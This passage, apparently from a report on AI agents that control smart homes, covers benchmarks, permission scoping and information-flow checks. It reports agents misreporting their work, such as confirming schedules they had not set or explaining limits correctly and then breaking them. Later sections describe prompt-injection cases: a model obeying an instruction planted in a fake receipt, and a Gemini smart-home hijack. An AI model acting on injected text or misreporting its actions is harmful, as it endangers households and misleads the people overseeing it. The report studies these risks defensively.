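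Fifteen people also compared the agent's choices with those of two earlier research agents, Sasha and SAGE. They rated how well each agent served an imaginary resident, whose device history GPT-4o had generated, and preferred the newer agent's choices. This comparison tests whether an agent can follow a profile, but not whether it can learn a correct one from a home where four people use the same thermostat.

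### Impossible requests

When a user asks for a device that doesn't exist, an agent may operate a different one. This request is easy to make in speech but not in a rule editor, where the menu lists only existing devices. When Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, it sometimes turned on the one in the living room. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with SAGE. Asked to set the dehumidifier in the store room to zero when there wasn't one there, the agent changed the dehumidifier in the study.

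*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was an early large-scale test of such requests, with more than 170,000 instructions in 100 simulated homes. Requests in its hardest category combine about six commands, some possible and some impossible. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 13 models tested. After seeing four worked examples, it handled every command correctly in 38% of these requests. GPT-4o did so in 23% with the examples and 2% without them.

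The 38% score is strict because one wrong command out of six fails the whole request. The same run scored 85.6% on F1, which gives partial credit by combining the share of issued commands that were correct with the share of required commands that the agent issued. The F1 score is the one to compare with the newer results.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) reports experiments with Home Assistant agents that included 250 of these mixed requests. A fast version of Grok 4 reached 89.9% F1 after software had optimised its prompt, followed by gpt-oss-120b at 88.6%, GPT-5 mini at 86.2% and DeepSeek-R1 at 85.4%. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B scored below 53%. The margin of error is up to 6.2 points, so the top scores are hard to distinguish from o3-mini's a year earlier. The researchers chose these models partly for their low cost, so the results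 are little guide to how well the best available models perform.

Ordinary software can catch many impossible commands. Jin and colleagues' software checks whether the room exists, then whether the device is in it, and then whether the device can do what the command requires. When the model also analyzed the request beforehand, these checks raised the share of impossible single commands that Qwen-2.5-7B correctly rejected from 14% to 87%. The agent still rejected 83% in a separate run without the prior analysis, so the checks probably accounted for most of the improvement. However, success on valid single commands fell from 67% to 50%.

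### Scheduled sequences

Scheduling was the weakest area in both benchmarks. The highest scheduling score in *SMH-Bench* was 70.7%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached when it had the summary of the home in advance. Many of these tasks involve setting up a lasting automation, such as turning on the hall and stair lights whenever a sensor detects movement. An error in an automation is worse than a failed command because the faulty rule stays in place.

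The main cause seems to be missing feedback. When an agent schedules commands in the *SimuHome* simulator, the simulator confirms that the schedule exists but doesn't indicate whether the commands will work. Real platforms have the same limitation, since someone may unplug a dehumidifier before the schedule runs. If an agent tries to set a device's fan speed immediately without first turning the device on, it gets an error message. If it schedules the same command for an hour later, the command fails then and the agent gets no error message.

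Scheduling also requires arithmetic with times. Among GPT-4.1's failures on feasible scheduling tasks, 40% involved the wrong device or command, 25% a mistake about time, and 19% an incomplete or faulty plan. It also often failed to detect the conflict in impossible tasks, such as having the washing finished by 5.30 when the machine needs until 6.

Seo and colleagues had the model review each schedule before and after it ran, but this repaired at most 18.5% of the failures that depended on one device finishing and none of those that required two devices to finish together. When the agent received immediate notice that its commands had failed, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. That notice isn't always available in a real home, but a platform could at least report every scheduled command that returned an error. It could also run the schedule in a fast simulation first, as the researchers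 suggest.

Recovering from faults in the home itself looks even harder. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Claude Opus 4.7 to help write 50 test cases covering power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, half-finished automations and similar faults, and scored the agents on 25 of them. The six models' F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%. The error margins overlap because there were so few cases, so the ranking means little. The scoring also compares each answer with a single reference list of commands, although there is often more than one good way to respond to a power cut.

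### Cheap schedules that break limits

An energy-scheduling study by Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) shows why average performance is a poor guide to safety. Five models scheduled a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric-car charger using half-hourly British electricity prices. On ordinary days, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest schedule every time. Over a test week, GPT-4o-mini's schedules cost £24.63, the lowest total of the three models in that test. A solver with perfect information produced schedules costing £24.10.

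The researchers then added limits that conflicted with keeping costs low. In one scenario, the appliances could draw at most 9 kilowatts together. The charger uses 7.4 and the dishwasher 1.8, so the two can't run at once. GPT-4o-mini broke this limit in every run. Across all conflict scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the limits in 92% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86%, Qwen-3 32B in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 70B in 50%. Claude's schedules for the test week had cost 37 pence more than GPT-4o-mini's.

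Claude still made mistakes. Given a 6.30 a.m. deadline with no slack, Claude and Gemini both explained the deadline correctly but then scheduled the appliance half an hour too late. Someone who read only the explanation would have approved the schedule. Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 invented schedules for some requests that had no solution. When Claude had to write its actions as ordinary text instead of structured tool calls, it sometimes fluently confirmed a schedule it had not set.

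Firmer instructions gave mixed results. When a prompt stated that hard limits take priority over cost, GPT-4o-mini reported every impossible request, up from half, but kept breaking the power limit. The same prompt caused Llama-3.3 to report none of the impossible requests, down from half.

Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate program with fixed rules check every schedule before an appliance starts. Zhao, Deng and colleagues built such a checker (*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, 2026). It rebuilds each day's plan and tests it against limits on power, appliance cycles and comfort. With Qwen 3.5 models, 83.3% of the single-appliance runs produced a workable schedule. Hewitt added a similar safeguard, a fixed check on the model's commands, to an assistant that runs entirely in the home (*Speaking to the Edge*, 2026). A checker can enforce only the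 limits it has been given, so it would allow a 3 a.m. wash beside the lodger's bedroom unless the household had ruled that out.

### What a clarifying question costs and gains

An agent that is unsure can ask, but each question takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save. Let $V_{\text{act}}$ be the expected value of acting now, $V_{\text{ask}}$ the expected value of acting after an answer, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. A question is worthwhile if

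$$V_{\text{ask}} - V_{\text{act}} > c.$$

A fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to decide when an agent should ask a clarifying question, as *Value of Information* (2026) argues. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose two lamps are on, the account holder says "turn off the lamp", and the agent's best guess is right nine times in ten. If a wrong guess takes ten seconds to fix, guessing loses one second on average, while asking takes five. If the request is to unlock a door for a delivery, and a wrong guess would leave the back door unlocked all afternoon, the agent should ask even if it is just as confident.

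*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the value of asking and the value of acting by simulating what would happen after each. It got better results with fewer questions than several alternatives, including models trained to ask. In a version where users could correct the answer afterwards, the agent often estimated that asking added nothing. This makes sense for a lamp, but not for an unlocked door when nobody is home to correct the agent.

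An agent can often work out what an unclear instruction means without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares agents that always ask with agents that search for information first, on the assumption that people's attention is limited. At home, the agent may only need to check the devices. If one bedroom lamp is on and the other is off, "turn on the lamp" clearly refers to the one that is off. When Jin and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-4o-mini on 50 tasks, the share of clear tasks that the agent completed without a needless question rose from 43% to 71%. It asked when it should in 75% of the ambiguous tasks, the same as before. In *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on vague requests rose from 61.3% to 91.3% when it could look things up and act step by step.

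Asking the user questions can't make up for an agent's mistakes in carrying out a request. When Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask about vague requests and also gave it feedback after failures, its success rate rose from 44% to at most 54%. In most of its errors on those requests, it chose the wrong device, used the wrong command or skipped a step, which the user's answers wouldn't fix.

### How small error rates add up

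A 2% error rate sounds low, but a request may take many steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Without that assumption, the share of sequences completed could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same sequence, to 98%, if they always occur together. For the same error rate per step, more sequences succeed when errors cluster, as they do when an agent misunderstands which room the person means and gets many steps wrong at once. An agent that notices and fixes half of its errors has an effective success rate of 99% per step and completes about 90% of the sequences.

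The HomeBench results fit this pattern. If o3-mini's 85.6% F1 were its success rate on each command, it would fully complete a request with 6.2 commands, the average in the mixed category, about 38% of the time, which is what the researchers measured. The match is partly luck, since F1 isn't exactly a success rate and requests varied in length. But the calculation shows how an agent can get most commands right and still fail most requests.

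Errors also accumulate over time. An agent that takes 40 actions a day with a 1% error rate makes $40 \times 0.01 \times 30 = 12$ errors a month on average. The average is the same whether or not the errors are independent, although related errors would cluster on a few days. If 11 of the 12 errors involve lamps, the household's safety depends on whether anything catches the other one. Nobody has measured the error rate in ordinary homes. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94% on simple control, 40 commands a day would produce about 72 failures a month, but many benchmark tasks are deliberately worded awkwardly, and most household commands are probably easier.

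### From rules to agents

Missing conditions are still hard to detect when an agent carries out instructions, so the most important finding about rules still applies. Confusion between events and states also remains, but the agent now resolves it. Silent failure may be more common with scheduled commands, because the agent gets no error. The ten classes of rule bug still matter to households because agents write automations.

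Formatting errors matter less because the platform can reject malformed output before acting on it. Models still make these errors, and they were the largest source of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 in *SMH-Bench*. Wrong substitutions, unrequested extras and correct explanations followed by wrong actions have no close counterpart in rules that people write themselves.

The biggest difference between a saved rule and an agent is repeatability. A household can test a rule once and then rely on it until something it depends on changes. An agent that interprets "get the house ready for the night" every evening may lock the back door on Monday and leave it unlocked on Tuesday. For routine tasks, it is safer for the household to have the agent draft an automation, check the draft, and let the platform run it. IoTGPT does something similar by storing commands that worked, and its success rate rose by up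 to 18% when the same tasks were repeated in different words.

Simulator tests leave out much of what makes an occupied home difficult. Language models wrote most of the requests by working backwards from a goal that software could check, whereas people often have no exact goal in mind. The simulated sensors give correct readings, which real ones may not. Neither *SMH-Bench* nor *SimuHome* tests an agent that serves several people with different wishes, and both cover only household devices. *DevicesWorld* (2026) is also a simulation, but its 6,140 tasks combine phones, computers and a home.

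A benchmark also gives equal weight to an unlocked front door and a lamp at the wrong brightness. Its software detects every such failure, but in a real house someone has to notice them. Measuring how serious failures are and how often people notice them would require a study that runs for months in ordinary homes, logs every action, and asks everyone who lives or works there what went wrong.

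## Granting access without giving too much

A household can't prevent every mistake its agent makes, but it can limit the harm. The principle of least privilege, which computer security has used since the 1970s, is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. Home Assistant's advice to expose the front-door sensor but not the lock follows this principle.

Software usually ends up with more access than it needs because broad access is convenient at first. A platform bundles a harmless operation and a dangerous one into a single permission, or an app requests on the first day everything it might ever need. The access token then stays valid for years, and nobody revokes it when the job is done.

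### Bundled permissions in SmartThings apps

In 2016, SmartThings had more third-party apps than any other smart-home platform. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash obtained the source code of 499 of these apps and compared the device operations each app could use with those it did use. The apps ran on a closed cloud service, so the researchers couldn't observe their internal workings and instead used software that analyses code without running it, along with test apps and manual checks.

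Of the apps studied, 55% did not use all the operations that came with the permissions they had requested, and 42% received permissions they had neither requested nor used. An app can belong to both groups, so the two figures can't be added together.

Two design decisions in SmartThings caused most of the excess access that apps had. SmartThings grouped operations into "capabilities", and the capability for locks covered both locking and unlocking. An app that needed only to lock the door at night could therefore also unlock it. The capability for alarms likewise covered both sounding the siren and silencing it. SmartThings also granted access to whole devices. Once someone selected a lock for an app, the app had full access to that lock, even if it had asked only for the battery level.

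To show the danger, the researchers built an app that posed as a battery monitor. It requested only battery access, but it could read every event the lock reported, including new PIN codes as the owner programmed them, and it sent the codes by text message.

Developers often had no way to request less access, and 68 of the apps provided extra features using operations they had never requested. Tightening a platform's permissions later will break apps like these, so it is better to separate locking from unlocking at the start. The same applies to an agent's tools. A single "control the lock" tool recreates the SmartThings problem because an agent that only needs to lock the door can also unlock it, even if its instructions restrict when to use the tool.

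### Tokens that outlast their purpose

Rule platforms such as IFTTT hold access tokens for each service a user connects. In *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) tested what IFTTT's tokens could do beyond the rules it offered. IFTTT had left out a rule for deleting Google Drive files because deletion seemed too risky, but its Google Drive token still permitted deletion. Another token could turn off the video surveillance in a home with a MyFox security system.

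These tokens often stayed valid for a long time, and the platform could renew those that expired. IFTTT also held the tokens of all its 11 million users in one service, so a single break-in could have exposed every connected home.

The researchers' remedy was to issue a separate token for each rule. Suppose someone wants the oven to turn off when the smoke alarm sounds:

1. The user approves access to the oven service once, in an app on their own phone. The app keeps a "transfer token", which it can exchange for narrower ones.
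2. When the user saves the rule, the app obtains a token that can only turn the oven off. The user doesn't see another permission request.
3. The app sends this narrow token to the cloud platform that runs the rules.
4. When the alarm sounds, the alarm service signs a record of the event. The oven service checks that the record is genuine and recent before it turns the oven off.

With this design, someone who broke into the platform could turn off the oven only after a real alarm. The design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule, and the platform could process 2.5% fewer rules. The larger obstacle is that the alarm and oven services would both have to adopt it.

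### Why agents request more than they need

An agent often has to start a task to find out which operations it involves, whereas a rule's operations are known when someone saves it. If the account holder says "deal with whatever the school wants", the agent must read the school's message to find out whether it needs the calendar, the card or permission to reply. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege for an agent as the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request, and acknowledges that this set is "often not known in advance".

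Developers can avoid the problem by requesting all permissions at setup. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that workplace agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials covering every task their role might include.

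Consumer products have also requested more access than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more than their features required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its features were read-only. Claude's Gmail and calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but its Google Drive connector included an optional permission to modify and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since.

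### Access left over from earlier steps

Agents can also start with little access and request more as they go. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends this approach. Starting this way reduces the access requested in advance, but it doesn't remove access that the agent has finished using.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the difference. Let $A_t$ be the permissions that an agent can use at step $t$ and $P_t$ the permissions that the step requires. The total excess over a task with $T$ steps is

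$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t \setminus P_t|,$$

which counts one unit for each unnecessary permission at each step. Take an agent that reads a bill, pays it and then messages the second adult to confirm. If it holds all three permissions throughout, the excess is $2+2+2=6$. If it gains each permission when needed and keeps it, the excess is $0+1+2=3$. If each permission expires after its step, the excess is zero.

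Across 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps, the average excess access was 26 for agents that received all the task's permissions at the start, 13 for agents that gained them gradually, and zero for agents whose permissions expired. The first two groups had the same amount of leftover access, meaning permissions they had used and no longer needed. Gradual requests removed only the access granted before it was needed.

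The researchers also gave Qwen2 7B, a small model, a simulated email task. After sending the required message, the model received a fake delivery receipt with an instruction to send another message to an outsider. It tried to do so in every run. The message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The model completed the required steps in every run. The result is clear, but it covers only one task, and the researchers had specified in advance what each step needed. A household agent would have to work that out and could get it wrong.

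### AC4A

AC4A, a research system (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), attaches permissions to resources, such as a calendar month or a particular credit card. Each permission combines a resource with an action, for example "read June 2026".

When the agent calls a tool, AC4A intercepts the call. Code supplied by the calendar application determines which permissions the call requires, and AC4A lets it through only if the permissions the user has granted cover all of them. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could check that month but could not check July or add an event on 29 June.

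The same permissions apply when an agent works through a browser. AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent isn't allowed to use before showing it the page. An agent with read access to June could see the calendar but not the button for saving an event. This could help limit agents that use a logged-in browser session, which token scopes don't restrict.

AC4A depends on accurate descriptions of each application and web page. Parts of a page that nobody has described remain visible, so a redesigned bank website could expose a button that AC4A used to hide. The researchers consider this dependence the most serious practical limitation. Permissions also last until someone removes them. If the account holder lets the agent change one event on a certain day, the agent can later delete another event that day.

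When an agent lacks a permission, AC4A can ask the user for it, look for a way to proceed without it, or have a model draft a permission for approval. It also has a mode that grants whatever the agent lacks, which AC4A describes as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough. The evidence comes from two case studies, a game and a flight booking. They show that blocking works but don't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent would fail to complete.

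### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent may use and what inputs it may give them. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A language model reads the request and writes a list of allowed calls. At first, the agent can only search for Alice's email.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against the list. It blocks anything that the list doesn't allow and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try another way.
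3. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a longer list that allows this.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, finds that the new list allows calls that the old one didn't. The change therefore needs approval.
5. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model now proposes allowing messages only to that name, and this change takes effect automatically because it only removes options.

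If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that list $P$ allows, an update from $P$ to $P'$ is automatic only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Sending email isn't on the list of permitted actions, so if the model follows the instruction, the software blocks the attempt.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every request for wider access. Only 6% of updates needed approval. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, but fewer with an earlier defence that removed whole tools.

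The solver can prove that a list hasn't grown, but not that the original list was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Progent also can't stop a harmful action that the list allows. If the agent is allowed to book any hotel, a misleading advertisement can still influence which one it picks.

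### MiniScope

MiniScope uses the scopes that services such as Gmail already offer. The agent submits its plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it. In simplified form, let $x_v$ be 1 if the solver selects scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v$$

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations that it allows. This needs a solver because scopes overlap: in Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route.

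If the plan needs new access, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or always. MiniScope keeps the account credentials away from the agent, checks each call, and adds the credentials only if the call is within the approved scopes.

In tasks that involved several applications, the permissions chosen by the language model GPT-5 allowed 12% more operations on average than the solver's, and those chosen by Qwen3-30B, another language model, allowed more than twice as many. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail use, in which users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Someone who makes five such requests a day would have to confirm one to three of them. The evaluation did not measure task completion.

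MiniScope can't grant permissions narrower than the scopes a service provides, so an agent that may send email may send it to anyone. "Always allow" also leads to permission creep. For each new task, the solver keeps every permanent permission and finds the smallest addition that the task needs, so the agent can end up with far more access than the task requires.

### Paying the electricity bill

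Suppose the account holder tells the agent to "find the electricity bill and pay it", and the bill is £84.20. With broad access, the agent can use the whole mailbox and make any payment from the bank account. With narrow access, it can only read emails from the electricity company and pay that company up to £120 a month, using bank details the account holder has saved.

| What happens | Full mail and bank access | One sender and one capped payee |
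|---|---|---|
| The agent reads £84.20 as £842 | It pays £842 | The cap blocks the payment |
| A scam email from another address gives "new bank details" | It may pay the scammer | It can't read the email or change the details |
| The agent pays the same bill twice | It pays £168.40 | The cap blocks the second payment |
| The January bill is £135 | It pays the bill | Someone has to raise the cap |
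| The company starts sending bills from a new address | It probably finds the bill | It finds no bill |

Restricting the agent to email from one sender matters even if its access to the mailbox is read-only. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read every message may be able to get into other accounts. Even if the bank offers read-only access, that isn't enough for this task because the agent has to make a payment.

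Of the three systems, Progent fits this example best. Its rules can require a particular sender, a particular payee and an amount of at most £120. MiniScope could limit the agent to reading mail, but not to reading mail from one sender. AC4A can't yet express a limit such as "under $200" without treating it as a separate kind of resource. But Progent's rules apply to each payment separately, so two payments of £84.20 would both pass. The payment tool or the bank has to track the monthly total.

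Developers may also have to add the check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether a particular call is allowed, given its payee and amount. Developers can therefore give an agent the payment tool or withhold it, but the £120 limit applies only if they program it.

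### Twelve scopes, five in use

Suppose the household agent has accumulated 12 scopes and used five of them in the past month. The household could let any scope expire after 30 days without use, or review the list once a month and decide which scopes to keep.

| Scope | Last used | 30-day expiry | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read temperatures, set thermostat, switch lights, read calendar (four scopes) | This week | Keeps | Keeps |
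| Read all email | This week, for a delivery | Keeps | Narrows to delivery companies |
| Edit calendar | September | Removes | Keeps |
| Unlock front door | October | Removes | Removes |
| View living-room camera | August, during a holiday | Removes | Removes |
| Pay with the shared card | June | Removes | Removes |
| Send email | May | Removes | Removes |
| Read contacts | May | Removes | Removes |
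| Close the main water valve | Never | Removes | Keeps |

Letting unused permissions expire leaves the agent with five scopes, while the review leaves it with seven, but the shorter list isn't clearly safer. The agent is supposed to close the water valve if a sensor detects a leak. It hasn't used that permission because there hasn't been a leak, and if the permission has expired by the time a pipe bursts overnight, the house floods. Removing permission to edit the calendar does much less harm, because the next person who asks for a dentist appointment can grant it again then.

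Automatic expiry suits permissions that the agent uses when someone is there to renew them. Permissions that have to work unattended need an exemption from expiry, a clear label and an occasional test. The platform should also show which automations depend on a permission before removing it. Otherwise, a holiday automation that uses the camera could fail next August without anybody noticing, as scheduled commands often do.

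Letting unused permissions expire doesn't narrow a broad email permission that the agent uses every week, even if the agent reads only delivery messages. A reviewer can spot this if the log shows which messages the agent opened. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent can still do after a permission changes. In AC4A, removing permission to read October's data has no effect if the agent still has permission to read the whole year's.

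The length of the expiry period matters too. If the agent last used the card on 10 June, by 5 December it has had unnecessary access for 178 days. A 30-day expiry would have cut this to 30 days, and permission for a single payment would have ended with that payment. Single-use permission is the better default for money and locks, since a household usually has time to approve each use. The agent can reasonably keep access to heating controls all winter.

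### Whether narrow access makes agents useless

One objection to limiting an agent's access is that people delegate so that they don't have to anticipate every step. If the agent stops whenever it needs something new, they might as well do the job themselves. Some restrictions do make agents less useful. In tests by Ji and colleagues, IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in a separate compartment, reduced task success by up to 34%. It also wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate actions in tasks that used several tools.

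However, their own system, SEAGENT, completed about as many tasks as an unrestricted agent. It tracks how information moves between tools and blocks particular dangerous paths. Together with Progent's results, this suggests that the loss in completed tasks comes more from crude restrictions than from restricting the agent at all. For example, an agent can still pay the electricity bill if its payment tool is limited to the electricity company, but not if the tool is blocked entirely.

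Those results come from benchmarks with well-defined tasks. Households also make open-ended requests, such as "tell everyone we've moved", which could involve a bank, a doctor, a school and a dozen shops. For these, the agent could start with permission to search the mailbox and list the organisations, then ask for access to the accounts that the household selects. This takes more effort than handing over every password, but families rarely move house.

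A household can also give an agent part of the information it requests instead of refusing the request. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules for allowing or denying access don't suit agents, and that a separate reasoning component should decide how much detail to release. For the electricity bill, that component might pass on the amount and the due date but not the rest of the email. The proposal is untested, and the component could misjudge a situation, so a household would still want a fixed limit on payments.

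*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that tests of these systems count the legitimate actions they refuse and the work they create for users, as well as the attacks they block. If an agent asks for approval too often, people may start approving its requests without reading them. A household can avoid many of these requests by saving a narrow set of permissions for each recurring job. The agent could then pay the electricity company every month without asking, and would need approval only for a new payee or an unusually large bill.

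## Keeping private data in and outsiders' instructions out

An agent may have good reasons to read email and to unlock the front door. If it can do both, a stranger might get in by emailing it instructions, because the agent may act on what it reads. A motion sensor and a social media account are also harmless separately, but if the agent posts publicly whenever someone moves at the door, burglars can tell when the family is away. Narrow permissions leave fewer of these risky combinations, but a system that checks each permission separately won't detect the ones that remain.

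Information-flow analysis, a method that computer scientists have developed since the 1970s, checks the link between a source and an action.

### Who can know and who can cause

In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) applied this method to IFTTT rules. They gave each trigger and action a secrecy label, which showed who could know about the event, and an integrity label, which showed who could cause it.

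The secrecy labels run from private, which covers only the user, to public. Between them are labels for people in a place, such as the home, and people in an online circle, such as Facebook friends. The integrity labels run from trusted, for events only the user can cause, to untrusted, for events anyone can cause. Weather reports and major news sites get a label close to trusted because outsiders would find them hard to manipulate.

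The labels stand for sets of people, so the check can be written with sets. Let $K(x)$ be the people who can know about event $x$, and $C(x)$ the people who can cause it. A rule with trigger $t$ and action $a$ is safe if

$$K(a) \subseteq K(t) \quad\text{and}\quad C(t) \subseteq C(a).$$

When a rule runs an action in response to a trigger, secrecy requires that everyone who can observe the action could already observe the trigger, and integrity requires that everyone who can cause the trigger could already cause the action.

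*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich et al., 2020) describes a rule that posts to Facebook whenever a sensor detects motion at the front door. If the posts are public, the rule violates secrecy, because anyone can see the post but only people near the house can see the movement. If the sensor faces the street, the rule also violates integrity, because any passer-by can make the account post.

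Another of their example rules unlocks the home when an email arrives with a certain keyword. Anyone can send an email, but only residents should be able to unlock the door, so $C(t)$ is larger than $C(a)$ and the rule violates integrity. The keyword works as a password, and anyone who guesses it can walk in. Checking secrecy labels alone would miss this problem.

Rules can also combine to cause a violation. In an example from Surbatovich and colleagues, one rule saves Facebook photos to a phone album when someone tags the user in them, and another publishes every new photo in that album. Anyone who can tag the user can then publish a picture under the user's name. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 30 rules, favouring popular ones, and found an average of 1.2 chains of rules per set.

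### How many rules are risky in practice

Surbatovich and colleagues checked 19,323 different rules that IFTTT users had shared by May 2016. They found a possible violation in 49.9% of them. Of all the rules, 16.7% possibly violated secrecy alone, 22.9% integrity alone, and 10.3% both. They couldn't see anyone's settings, so they made cautious assumptions, such as treating a cloud folder as shared. When they counted only rules that failed under every plausible label, the share fell to 37%. They also examined a random sample of the violating rules by hand and could imagine no realistic harm from just over a third of the sample.

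Cobb and colleagues instead studied rules people had installed, collecting 732 applets (IFTTT's newer name for its rules) from 28 users. They split the few applets that had several actions, which brought the total to 743 single-action rules. The automated check flagged about 57% of these as potential violations. After considering what each rule was for, the researchers concluded that just over 3% of all rules could cause secrecy harm and 8.6% posed serious integrity risks.

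The gap is so large mainly because the labels don't measure consequences. Of the rules with a possible secrecy violation, 42% only wrote to a log or sent the user a notification. Every participant asked about the cloud files their rules used said the files were private. Logs and notifications also made up 64% of the possible integrity violations, and an outsider gains little by adding a line to someone's spreadsheet. Other rules had triggers such as a price change at the retailer Best Buy, which is unlikely to change its prices just to trigger someone's rule. An attacker would also often need to know that a rule existed and any secret phrase it used.

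The low figures come from a narrow sample. The researchers recruited the 28 participants, 27 of them men, through home-automation forums in 2018. Each had at least five applets and agreed to install a browser extension that collected them. People harmed by their rules may have left those forums. The researchers also judged many rules by their titles and couldn't see what happened when a rule started an automation outside IFTTT. They counted such rules as risky, including 40 in the integrity figure, so the true share could be lower or higher.

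The labels miss some problems. A rule that turns off the kitchen lights when the bedroom lights go off passes the check because people in the home can observe both events, but it still reveals to anyone in the kitchen what is happening in the bedroom. Cobb and colleagues also found rules that monitored incidental users without violating either condition. One participant's door unlocked without any outsider's involvement while its owner was at Disneyland, because IFTTT received a location update before the phone had determined its location.

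### What changes when an agent chooses the link

The owner of an IFTTT rule decides in advance which source leads to which action, whereas an agent makes that decision each time. The agent with 12 scopes in the earlier example could read from five sources (temperatures, calendar, email, camera and contacts) and act in seven ways. This gives $5 \times 7 = 35$ possible links, not counting those that combine several steps. After the 30-day expiry, three sources and two actions remain, which gives six links. Removing unused permissions therefore cuts the possible links by a larger share than it cuts the scopes, in this case 83% compared with 58%.

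An outsider also has more influence over an agent than over a rule. An outsider can trigger a rule, but the owner has already chosen what it does. An agent reads emails, invitations and web pages to decide what to do next, so their text can affect which action it takes. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in an outsider's text that it was meant to treat only as data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, as ordinary language.

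False data can cause harm even without a hidden instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains a criminal's account number, that number can stay in the agent's memory until someone asks for the payment. The agent can then follow the request exactly and still send the money to the wrong person.

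Some useful tasks require an agent to follow an outsider's instructions while it has access to private data, which is risky. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an email assistant to reply to a message with whatever information the sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. The sender then chooses the question, and the agent searches private mail for the answer. This is convenient if the sender is the user's child's school, but dangerous if it is someone pretending to be the school.

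The 3% and 8.6% therefore don't carry over to household agents. Those figures are for fixed rules, most of which did little harm when they went wrong, whereas a single agent may both read a stranger's message and control a lock. Most requests have nothing to do with strangers, so the share of the agent's actions that go wrong could still be tiny, but an attacker needs to find only one harmful link between what the agent reads and what it controls.

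### A home assistant that followed outside text

In August 2025, researchers showed that text Google's Gemini was asked to read could make it operate devices in a home. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that the actions included opening windows and turning off lights. The researchers had told Google in February, and by the time of the demonstration Google said it had fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority (2025).

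Andy Wen, a security director at Google, called such attacks "exceedingly rare" in the real world but expected the problem to last for a while. He was describing attacks Google knew of in 2025, and agents have since gained access to more accounts and devices. His statement is reasonable evidence that most households weren't targets then, but weak evidence of how well an agent would resist a determined attacker.

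Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the company filters emails and files for malicious instructions, reminds the model to stick to the user's task, and requires the user to confirm some risky actions. Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026) that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google also uses fixed rules about which tools the model may use after others, because it can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model.

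### Separating instructions from data

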